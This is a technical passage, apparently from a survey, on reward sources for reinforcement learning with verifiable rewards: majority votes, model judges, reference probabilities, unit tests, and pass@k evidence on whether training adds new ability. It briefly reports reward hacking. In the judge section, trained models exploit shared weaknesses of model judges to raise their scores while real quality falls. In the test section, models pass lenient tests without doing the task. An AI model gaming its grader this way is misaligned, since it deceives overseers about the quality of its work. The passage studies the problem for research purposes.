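The scale also doesn't separate verifier-grounded from generator-grounded data. In a table of about 35 methods, Yang and colleagues mark whether the reward, the environment and the tasks come from within the learning process. Absolute Zero and R-Zero, another system that sets its own tasks, receive the same marks, with rewards and tasks from within and the environment from outside. But Absolute Zero gets its answers by running Python, while R-Zero uses a majority vote among the solver's own attempts. If the solver usually makes the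 same mistake, the vote will mark it right, but Python will mark it wrong. The survey covers this difference separately, when it discusses the evidence behind a reward.

Some of the newest systems in the table generate the task, the answer and the test. EvoEnv writes Python environments and keeps only those that pass tests of validity, difficulty and novelty. CURE trains one process to write both programs and unit tests, so that improvement in either exposes faults in the other. Such systems can keep producing tasks after a fixed collection has become too easy, but a single mistaken idea can affect all three components at once. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that models which learn from their own supervision may stop improving at a lower level than those with a reliable outside source, and they recommend keeping some independent check even when the rest of the process is automated.

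## Votes, model judges and faulty tests

A training system can lack an independent check even if it has an answer key, a marking program and a reward of 1 or 0. R-Zero lacks one because its answer key is a vote among the model's own attempts. The false-belief test helps to identify other such systems by checking whether accepted data would contain the generator's mistakes.

### A vote as the answer key

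*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on a test's questions without seeing the answers. The model makes 64 attempts at each question, and a program takes the most common final answer as the label. Attempts that match the label get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. GRPO then updates the model on 32 of the 64 attempts.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training. The first three tests are in mathematics, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

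| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0.0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | – |

Training on one test also raised scores on the others. A trained model can also score higher than the original model's majority vote. On AMC, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on single attempts after training was more than 20 points higher than its score from a 16-attempt vote before training. The program takes a new vote at every step, so the labels can improve as the model does.

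But the labels were often wrong on hard questions. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's vote was right on only 37% of questions at the start and rarely on more than 50% later. Even so, Zuo and colleagues point out, 92% of the individual rewards were correct at the start. When a model's wrong answers are scattered, most of them also differ from the wrong label, so they correctly earn a reward of 0.

Even with that figure, training can reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose that 10 of 64 attempts give the same wrong answer, 6 give the right one, and the other 48 give various wrong answers. The 10 win the vote, so the program rewards only them. It is right to give the 48 no reward, which makes 75% of the rewards correct, but only the 10 wrong attempts become more likely. Computed over all 64 attempts, the GRPO advantage would be 2.32 for those 10 and −0.43 for the rest, including the 6 correct ones.

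The improvement must therefore come from questions where the vote is right, or from something other than the answers. One result suggests that something other than the answers matters. MATH-500 sorts its questions into five levels of difficulty, and before training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest level and 36.3% on the third. If the model were limited only by its mathematical ability, it should have scored highest on the easiest questions. Its answers to those questions averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training they averaged 624 tokens, and 71.2% were correct. Much of the gain may have come from learning to finish an answer in a usable form. On the hardest level the score rose less, from 22.3% to 39.2%, which Zuo and colleagues attribute to the model's lack of prior knowledge.

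### When a shared error wins

Suppose a developer asks a model how many leap years fell between 1897 and 1907. The answer is one, 1904, because 1900 was not a leap year. The model applies the full rule in 40% of its attempts. In the other 60% it counts every year divisible by four and answers two.

In a typical group of 65 attempts, 39 give the answer two and 26 give the answer one. Two is wrong, but it becomes the label because it has the most votes, so the wrong attempts get an advantage of 0.82 and the right ones get −1.22. Training then makes the error more common, and the next vote is even more likely to pick the same wrong answer. A calendar program would have marked the 26 attempts as correct and the other 39 as wrong.

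More attempts make this worse. With 5 attempts the vote is right 32% of the time, with 65 about 5%, and with 501 less than once in 100,000. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give a general bound for questions with two possible answers. Let $\rho$ be the chance that one attempt is right and $m$ the number of attempts, which is odd. For any $\gamma > 0$,

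$$\rho \ge \tfrac12 + \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(\text{vote wrong}) \le e^{-2m\gamma^2}, \qquad \rho \le \tfrac12 - \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(\text{vote wrong}) \ge 1 - e^{-2m\gamma^2}$$

A larger vote therefore reveals more reliably what the model usually says. If that is wrong, the vote becomes reliably wrong.

Wang and colleagues distinguish this error from chance variation in a small sample, and their training method addresses only the chance variation. It updates the model more cautiously when the vote is close, and it matched or beat the strongest earlier voting method in 24 of 30 comparisons. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) likewise accepts a majority answer as correct only if agreement is strong. Neither precaution would catch an error the model makes confidently, and Wang and colleagues say that nobody can generally identify such errors without outside supervision. Majority-vote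 labels are generator-grounded even when an exact program applies them.

### R-Zero over ten rounds

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extends voting to questions that the system generates itself. Two copies of one base model take turns in training, one as questioner and one as solver. The questioner gets the highest reward when half of the solver's attempts match the majority answer, and it loses reward for questions worded like others in the batch. The solver then trains on questions where agreement was neither very low nor very high, with the majority answer as the label. The paper reports that this raised Qwen3-4B-Base's scores by 6.49 points on mathematics tests and 7.54 points on general reasoning tests.

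In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds. The team includes two of the method's developers. The same base model's average score on seven mathematics tests started at 46.2, peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 34.6 by the tenth.

They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol to check 200 generated questions from each round. In the first round, 76.5% were valid, meaning they had no missing conditions, ambiguous terms or contradictions. By the fifth round this had fallen to 39.5%, and among the questions that passed the agreement filter it was 27.6%. The filter probably lowered the share of valid questions because a question with a missing condition has no settled answer. The solver's attempts therefore split, and the filter counts a split as a sign of useful difficulty.

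The majority answers used as the answer key also became less accurate. In the tenth round, they were right on only 2.1% of valid questions. A language model supplied the reference answers for this measurement, so some of the apparent errors may be its own, but the solver also fell below the base model on ordinary tests, which suggests that the answer key did get worse.

The questions also became repetitive. The five most common types made up 17% of the solver's training questions in the first round and 69% by the fifth. R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares wording, so the questioner could repeat an exercise with different words or symbols.

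Li and colleagues tested whether invalid questions did harm by training two solvers on matched sets of 1,273 questions. One set contained 507 invalid questions, and the other contained repaired versions of them. The solver trained on the repaired set scored 49.9 on the mathematics tests, and the other scored 46.5.

Their own system, R-Quest, first teaches the solver to reject invalid questions, using examples that GPT-5.6-Sol labelled. To catch repeats, a frozen copy of the base model compares each new question with eight others from the same batch. R-Quest reached its best score, 51.9, in the tenth round, though its majority answers were still right on only 54.7% of valid questions. Part of this stability came from an outside model, GPT-5.6-Sol, whose labelled examples made up 10% of the solver's training data in every round.

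R-Zero fails the false-belief test on both its questions and its answers, because the same base model's beliefs shape both. Absolute Zero, by Zhao and colleagues, instead gets its answers by running code.

### Judges, rubrics and stored answers

Voting needs a short final answer that many attempts can share, which essays and advice don't have. The table, based on the survey by Yang and colleagues, compares the main ways to score such responses.

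| Reward | How it scores a response | What it needs | Where that comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model | A network predicts which responses people would prefer | Comparisons between responses | People, or a model in their place |
| Judge with a rubric | A language model checks the response against a list of criteria | The criteria | People, expert answers or a model |
| Judge with a reference | A language model decides whether the response agrees with a stored answer | A reference answer | The dataset |
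| Reference probability | The model in training computes how probable the stored answer is after its own reasoning | A reference answer | The dataset |
| Confidence | The model in training computes how certain it is | Nothing | The model itself |

The false-belief test can give different results for the same judge, depending on the rubric. Suppose a model writes an essay that credits Galileo with inventing the telescope, and a rubric asks whether the essay names the inventor correctly. If the rubric contains nothing else, a judge that learned the popular story will approve the mistake. If a historian has added that Dutch spectacle makers had telescopes first, the judge can reject the mistake by comparing the two statements. That part of the data is then verifier-grounded, provided that the judge reads both texts correctly. It is generator-grounded if the historian's note is missing or if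 another model wrote the rubric from memory.

Some developers strengthen a judge by controlling its input. Yang and colleagues describe ZeroGUI, a system for training models to operate computers, whose judge uses screenshots to decide whether a task is complete. The judge does not receive the model's own claim of success, and the model earns a reward only if repeated judgements all agree. The screenshots provide evidence from outside the model being trained, but another model interprets them.

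Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested what happens when a model trains against a judge for a long time. They treated one capable model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and had it score responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores, then used them as judges in reinforcement learning. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If the judge gave 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the reward was 7.4.

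Some of the judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Both kinds agreed about equally well with the standard on a fixed set of responses. But when the immediate judges were used for training, models earned ever higher rewards from them while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Giving these judges rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b did not solve the problem. Models trained with the reasoning judges scored highly with gpt-oss-120b as well.

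Liu and colleagues found that those high scores came from responses that exploited weaknesses shared by several model judges. One of these judges, GPT-4.1, preferred the responses to a stronger model's creative writing about 90% of the time. A judge's agreement with a standard on existing text is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform once a model is trained on its scores. Checking with a second judge of similar origin may not reveal the problem.

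### Rewards without a separate verifier

Some methods have a stored answer but no program or judge to compare it with the response. They reward the model for reasoning that makes the stored answer more probable. If $x$ is the question, $z$ the model's reasoning and $y^\star$ a reference answer of $n$ tokens, the reward in a method called RLPR starts from

$$r(x, z, y^\star) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(y^\star_i \mid x, z, y^\star_{<i})$$

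RLPR scores a line of reasoning by the average probability that the model then gives to the tokens of the reference answer. Suppose the answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. The average is 0.60, although the probability of the whole answer is only 0.008. Averaging therefore keeps one unlikely token from removing almost all of the reward. RLPR also subtracts the score that the answer gets without the reasoning, so that reasoning does not earn a reward just because the answer is easy to predict.

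A related method, VeriFree, uses the probability of the whole answer. The gradient of its objective has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[p_\theta(y^\star \mid x, z)\big(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^\star \mid x, z)\big)\Big]$$

The first part makes helpful reasoning more likely, as a reward would. The second is the gradient of the ordinary imitation loss on the stored answer, weighted by how well the reasoning supports that answer. The method learns the reasoning by trial and error and the answer by imitation.

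The model's own probabilities determine such rewards, but the stored answer supplies outside evidence. A model that credits Galileo will give "Dutch spectacle makers" a low probability and receive a low reward. A stored answer that came from a person or a measurement can correct the model, but if a related model wrote it, the data is generator-grounded.

*DARL* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards on six tests of knowledge and mathematics. The reference-based methods used training questions from a web-derived collection, including 77,700 outside mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 37.7 before training, 45.5 after training with VeriFree, 47.5 with majority votes, 48.8 with rule-based checks and 50.0 with RLPR. Llama 3.1 8B started at 32.7 and reached 34.8 with rule-based checks and 38.1 with RLPR.

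*DARL* addresses these rewards' bias towards the exact wording of the reference. It adds a reward when the model's answer is less probable than the reference, within a limit, and treats this as a sign that the answer says the same thing in different words. The average rose to 51.3 for Qwen and 38.2 for Llama. No check confirms that the two answers agree, so this part of the reward depends on the generator's judgement.

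### When the reward teaches nothing

The Qwen scores above are close together although the rewards differ greatly in reliability. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme example, in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. The same rewards generally failed to help models from other families. Zuo and colleagues cite this work as a reason to test reinforcement learning on several kinds of model, so their results include Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models.

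A random reward carries no information about any answer. In the simplest form of GRPO it should not even move the model in a consistent direction. If a coin toss sets each reward, the advantage $A_i$ depends only on the coins, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[A_i]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x)\big] = 0$$

Even with random rewards, the full method can still push a model in a consistent direction, because it limits how far each update moves a probability. Suppose the limit is 20% either way. Once a token with a probability of 0.02 rises above 0.024, GRPO no longer applies rewards that would raise it further, only those that would lower it. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08, but it can fall below its lower limit of 0.72, where GRPO applies only rewards that would raise it. With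 random rewards, the limit therefore tends to favour tokens that are already probable. If a model's usual approach happens to suit mathematics, using it more often could raise the score.

That is one possible explanation. Sharpening, in which training strengthens the answers a model already prefers, would have a similar effect. Another possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the pretraining data. A model that has memorised some of the answers may need only a little training to produce them. Wang and colleagues mention studies that raise concerns about contamination alongside Shao and colleagues' finding.

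Improvement under reinforcement learning therefore does not prove that the verdicts taught the model anything. A fairer measure is how much more the same model gains with the real reward than with a random one. Zuo and colleagues compare mainly with the untrained model, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the votes and how much any reward would have brought out. The same problem applies to verifier-grounded rewards, because even when a perfect check guarantees that the accepted answers are right, a model may improve for reasons unrelated to the check.

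### Tests that reject correct programs

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the distinct words in a text. The original programmer's function returns them in alphabetical order, and the unit test compares the result with that exact list. A function that returns the words in order of appearance does what the user asked but fails the test.

GRPO would make attempts that happened to sort the words more likely and the others less likely, so the model would learn an unstated convention from the programmer who wrote the test. Passing programs are verifier-grounded for the property the test checks, which is a match with one particular list. Whether they also satisfy the request depends on how well the programmer put the request into the test.

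False rejections matter most when they follow a pattern. If a test passes 90% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones, selection with it can work with a generator that is wrong up to 90% of the time, according to the formula of Feng and colleagues. If the test also rejected, at random, half of the correct programs it now passes, that limit would fall only to 82%, and the main effect would be wasted attempts. If it instead rejected every program of a certain style, that style would be missing from the training data no matter how many attempts the generator made.

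Mathematics has the same problem on a smaller scale. A program that compares text may reject 0.5 when the stored answer is 1/2. Yang and colleagues describe two small language models, xVerify and TinyV, that reduce such false rejections by helping to recognise equivalent answers, but the verdict then depends partly on a model's judgement. Even in Lean, a proof attempt that runs out of time has not been shown to be wrong.

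Tests can also be too lenient, and a model can learn to pass them without doing the task. One precaution is to hide some tests from the model. In RLEF, a method for competitive programming, a program that passes the public tests must then pass private ones, and the reward depends on the final result. Hidden tests catch programs that work only on the visible examples, but they can be based on the same misunderstanding of the task as the public tests.

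Researchers disagree about how well training tolerates wrong verdicts. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training language models on such verdicts is robust to erroneous rewards, but it cites a paper titled *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Random and systematic errors affect training so differently that a single error rate is unlikely to settle the question.

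### Correct answers with unchecked reasoning

In RLVR, even a check with no errors usually examines only the final answer. Developers often assume that the reasoning before that answer explains how the model reached it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with two measures.

The first, causal importance, asks whether the model uses its reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token $k$ and record the probability $p_k$ of the model's final answer at that point. If $T$ is the full length, then

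$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(p_k, p_T\big)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 from the first token to the last, the score is 0, because the reasoning changed nothing. A high score means that the answer became likely only late in the reasoning.

The second measure, sufficiency, is whether a reader could follow the reasoning to the answer. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning and have another model, GPT-4o mini, work it out twice, once with the original question and once without it. The score is 1 if both results agree. The standard is lenient, since reasoning can pass with steps missing.

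Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, each with a program that marks the answer. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. In geometry, for instance, the model learned to write out slopes and intersections that a reader could check. On puzzles about rearranging a matrix, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

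The simplest explanation is that the model did not need to reason in words on many of these puzzles. When Yu and colleagues trained it to answer directly, it did at least as well on most of the puzzles where both measures had ended low. The result comes from small models and short puzzles, so it does not show that the long reasoning of larger models is equally unnecessary. But it shows that a reward for correct answers does not specifically encourage a model to write reasoning that it uses or that others can follow.

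By the false-belief test, the answers in such data are verifier-grounded and the working is generator-grounded. A student model trained on the solutions imitates both, and most of the tokens are in the unchecked working.

Developers can also try to score the steps. Yang and colleagues describe Math-Shepherd, which has a model continue from each step several times and counts how often the continuations reach the stored answer. If 6 of 8 continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75. This measures whether a step tends to lead to the right answer, so a false statement that later steps usually ignore can still score well. DeepSeekMath V2 uses a language model to judge whether a written proof is complete and rigorous. This examines the steps themselves but has the same problems as other model judges.

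Yu and colleagues found two ways to improve a model's scores on their measures, causal importance and sufficiency. One was to fine-tune the model to imitate a small number of good worked solutions before reinforcement learning. The other was to add both measures to the reward, which raised both scores without lowering accuracy. The added reward makes the model rely on its reasoning and write it more clearly, but neither measure tests whether each step is true.

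## Whether verified training goes beyond the base model

RLVR may raise a model's score by making it more likely to write correct solutions that it already wrote occasionally, or by enabling it to write solutions that it could not write before. If it does only the first, the solutions still come from pretraining, mostly on human text, and the verifier selects among them. If it does the second, it adds something that imitation did not supply.

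A model can solve more problems if it gets more attempts, so researchers usually fix the number of attempts and count a problem as within reach if at least one succeeds.

### Counting attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1%, a pass@100 of 63% and a pass@256 of 92%. A model that solves it in 90% of attempts has a pass@256 of practically 100%. With many attempts, pass@k therefore shows whether a model can solve a problem at all but barely reflects how reliably it does so.

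Researchers don't know $p$, so they draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all groups of $k$ attempts that contain no correct attempt. If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, 15 of the 70 groups of four contain only failures, so the estimated pass@4 is 55/70, or 79%. When $k$ equals $n$, the estimate is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did. A problem that a model solves once in 256 attempts on average would score 0 in 37% of tests with 256 attempts, so chance can determine whether a problem counts as solved.

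A benchmark score averages over many problems, so the ranking of two models can reverse as $k$, the number of attempts per problem, grows. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of its attempts. After training, it solves six of them in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other four. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 54% and the base model 5%. With 18 or more, the base model scores higher. With 256, it is almost certain to solve all ten problems, while the trained model still solves six.

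### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to versions that other researchers had trained by RLVR. The six tests ranged from school problems (GSM8K) to competition problems (AIME 2024), with 128 to 1,024 attempts at each problem.

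The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on all six tests. On one of these, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Results were similar on programming tests and questions about images, although most of those experiments started from models that had already had some fine-tuning.

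The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had missed. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a run of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Guessing could distort the mathematics results. A program that guessed at random among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. They also removed the AIME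 problems that the base model could guess without any working. The curves on the remaining 18 of the 30 problems looked much the same as before.

Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection and on MATH-500:

| Training steps | Competition problems: pass@1 | Competition problems: pass@256 | MATH-500: pass@1 | MATH-500: pass@256 |
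|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the improvement on single attempts came in the first 150 steps, while most of the fall in pass@256 came later. The paper also compares six reinforcement learning methods on three sets of problems, and in 10 of those 18 comparisons the trained model's pass@256 was above the base model's. All 18 differences were small, ranging from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 1.2. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that RLVR failed to extend the range of problems the model can solve than that it always narrows that range.

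Distillation from a stronger teacher expanded the range of problems a model could solve more than learning from a verifier did. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed well above its base model throughout the curve.

Yue and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains why language models differ from AlphaGo Zero, which kept improving after starting from random play. Like AlphaProof, a language model needs pretraining to find its first successes. But pretraining also restricts the search, since most text that is far from the base model's usual output is nonsense and fails the check.

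### A longer training run

Researchers at NVIDIA reported the opposite result in *ProRL* (2025). On many reasoning tasks, their starting model found no correct solution even in 256 attempts, the most the paper's curves show, while the trained model succeeded every time. They concluded that reinforcement learning can discover solution methods that the starting model lacks, given enough training and unfamiliar enough tasks.

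*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a technical report from NVIDIA, describes the training of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. The training used about 136,000 problems with automatic checks: 40,000 in mathematics, 37,000 logic puzzles, 25,000 in science, 24,000 in programming and 10,000 that tested whether the model followed instructions such as writing three paragraphs. The run had eight stages and took about 16,000 GPU-hours.

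The model kept exploring for so long because training skipped questions on which all attempts succeeded or all failed, and allowed larger increases than decreases in a token's probability. As in R1-Zero's training, the KL penalty was weak and the researchers updated its reference model during training, in this case when progress stalled.

Average single-attempt scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Puzzle scores probably rose most because the starting model had been trained on puzzles least. The training and validation puzzles came from the same 96 types.

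This experiment differs from most of those by Yue and colleagues in starting point as well as length. NVIDIA began with a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so the model had already learned to imitate long solutions. *ProRL* is therefore evidence about what reinforcement learning adds to a distilled model, and a base model might have responded differently.

### Twenty steps in a row

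Suppose a puzzle requires 20 correct steps in a row, and a model chooses the right step 10% of the time. It solves the puzzle with probability $0.1^{20}$, or $10^{-20}$. A computer that made a billion attempts a second would take about 3,000 years, on average, to solve it once. If training raises the chance of getting each step right to 95%, the model solves the puzzle with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

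In any feasible test, the solution would seem absent before training and common afterwards, even though the model could already take every step and was only unlikely to take them all in one attempt. The calculation assumes that there is only one route and no way to recover from a wrong step. Real solutions often allow corrections and alternative routes, which makes the numbers less extreme.

This weakens *ProRL*'s conclusion. A rise from no successes in 256 attempts to success every time could mean that the model learned a new method, but it could equally mean that it became reliable at steps it already knew. Greater reliability would have the largest effect on the logic puzzles, which often require long chains of exact steps.

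The evidence from Yue and colleagues also becomes narrower, because their tests can detect an existing ability only on problems that the base model is already fairly close to solving. To solve a 20-step problem once in 1,000 attempts, a base model must choose each step correctly about 71% of the time, since $0.71^{20}$ is about 0.001. On longer problems, pass@1,024 would be near zero whether the base model lacked one essential step or was slightly unreliable at every step.

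A further test by Yue and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it relies on an average that a few decisive tokens barely change. For two AIME problems, they measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model, using perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. The solutions were about as predictable as the base model's own most predictable ones, and Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model could already have written them. But suppose the base model gives 980 tokens of a solution a probability of 0.9 each and 20 decisive ones a probability of 0.1 each. The perplexity is 1.16, compared with 1.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9, although the chance of choosing all 20 decisive tokens is again $10^{-20}$.

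Training that only raises the probability of steps a model could already take can still change the model a lot. AlphaZero started with a random network that could choose any legal chess move, and training only changed the probabilities of those moves. Whether a new solution counts as new knowledge therefore depends on how unlikely the necessary steps were before training, and on how many of their probabilities had to change together.

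### A small share of the tokens

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, measured such changes directly by comparing the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B with those of two versions trained by RLVR. One used SimpleRL, a conservative form of GRPO, and the other used DAPO, which has no KL penalty and allows larger increases in probability. The researchers had each trained model write solutions, then ran the base model on the same text and compared the probabilities at every position.

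They were nearly identical at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. To test whether the remaining positions explained the better scores, the researchers let the base model write solutions but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two disagreed strongly. The table counts only the tokens that changed as a result.

| Training method and test | Base model's accuracy | Accuracy with some tokens from the trained model | Tokens changed per solution |
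|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 8.2% | over 25% | 38 (3.9%) |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 5.3% | over 14% | 13 (1.5%) |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 8.2% | over 44% | 280 (7.8%) |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 5.0% | over 33% | 230 (6.5%) |

In each case, these few tokens were enough to match the trained model's accuracy. The reverse exchange was just as effective. Inserting about 29 base-model tokens into each SimpleRL solution on AIME 2024 cut accuracy from 25.5% to below 8.3%, although most of the inserted tokens looked reasonable.

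At these positions, the trained models' most probable token was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time for SimpleRL and more than 80% for DAPO. RLVR had mostly reordered tokens that were already likely under the base model. According to the paper, the rarer cases in which training promoted an improbable token may still matter for better reasoning.

These results support the view that RLVR makes existing steps likelier, but the small percentages can be misleading. Most tokens in a mathematical solution, such as the second half of a word or the next digit in a copied number, would be predictable to any competent model. The trained model also determined where to intervene and what to write, which the base model could not have done alone. If the base model gave each of the 38 changed tokens a probability of 0.2, it would choose all of them about once in $10^{27}$ solutions.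 It would not need all of them, since it already gets 8% of its answers right. Still, a sparse change can lead to solutions that ordinary sampling would hardly ever find.

The researchers also examined a version of the model trained to imitate target text through supervised fine-tuning. Its probabilities differed from the base model's at many more positions than those of the model rewarded for correct answers, and the differences appeared throughout the solution.

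### Similar reasoning without reinforcement learning

If RLVR mostly reorders existing options, other methods should draw out the same reasoning from a base model. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, describe two papers that support this. Karan and Du (2025) matched the accuracy of RLVR-trained models without further training of the base model, by repeatedly resampling its responses, guided by the probability the model assigned them. This method needs no verifier, so the improvement cannot have come from a verifier's verdicts. The theory of sharpening predicts such an improvement when a model's most probable responses are often right.

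Venhoff and colleagues (2025) searched a base model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for directions that correspond to kinds of reasoning. Adding such a direction to the activations steers the model towards that kind of reasoning. They found that these directions existed before the later training, and concluded that the training teaches a model when to use each kind.

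Bangera and Gupta asked whether a model's internal response to mistakes changes during RLVR. They studied 13 stages in the training of OLMo-2-1B, an openly documented model with 1 billion parameters. They planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions to school mathematics problems, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained simple classifiers to detect the errors from the model's activations. The classifiers for this kind of error scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every stage (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), with no clear trend. Results for two other kinds of error were similarly flat.

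A flat result could mean that the method is too crude to detect any change. To rule this out, a classifier was trained to tell early stages of training from late ones. It scored 0.93 on activations at the final answer and close to chance on those at the intermediate steps. In this model, RLVR had changed how the answer was produced but had made little detectable change to the reasoning before it.

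However, accuracy on single attempts rose only from 58.0% to 61.3% in this experiment, so there was little new ability for the classifiers to find traces of. The earliest stage was step 200, so the experiment also misses any changes before then. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found, but this is a difference of only three problems out of 128.

### Narrowing at the first step

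Several of these studies found that trained models solve fewer problems than their base models when both have many attempts. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, investigated where in a solution this happens. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must reach a target number using each given number once. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can list every solution, so the researchers could see which ones a model never found.

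In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B was trained with PPO and sampled 320 times on each of 150 new puzzles. Between step 50 and step 275, accuracy on single attempts rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but the share of all valid solutions that the model found fell from 33.7% to 11.1%, and pass@256 fell from 59.6% to 38.5%. The base model's pass@256 was lower, at 22.8%, because fewer than 3% of its answers had a valid format. Early training therefore raised pass@256 by teaching the model to use a valid format, and later training reversed much of that gain.

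Zhou and Li measured the probability the model assigned to valid solutions at different stages of training. Most of the loss in probability was in the part of the solution before the first calculation. By the end of training, the typical probability of a token in this opening had fallen by a factor of about 90, while that of later tokens had fallen by only about a quarter.

The model could still complete some solutions that it now rarely began. When the researchers asked for a solution with a particular first number and operation, the trained model produced one in 1.8% of attempts. When they supplied only that opening, such as "4 ×", it succeeded in 21.2%. Earlier in training, it had succeeded in 11.3% of attempts with the same help, so it had become better at finishing these solutions while becoming less likely to start them.

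A missing solution may therefore reflect a changed preference more than a lost ability. Zhou and Li restored some of the variety by blending part of the final network with weights from training step 50. This increased the share of solutions found by 37% without reducing accuracy on single attempts. They saw similar narrowing in the opening steps of solutions from 7- and 14-billion-parameter models on ordinary mathematics tests, where errors in later steps also contributed.

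### Too much practice on solved problems

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain the fall in pass@256 by which problems a model trains on. If $p$ is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, a small increase in $p$ raises pass@k at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[1 - (1-p)^k\big] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For $k = 256$, this rate is 256 when $p$ is close to 0, about 20 when $p$ is 1%, and less than a trillionth when $p$ is 1/8. Training usually makes only 8 or 16 attempts per problem, so even one success suggests that pass@256 is already close to 100%. More training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256, but still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often, which can make it less likely to find unusual solutions to other problems.

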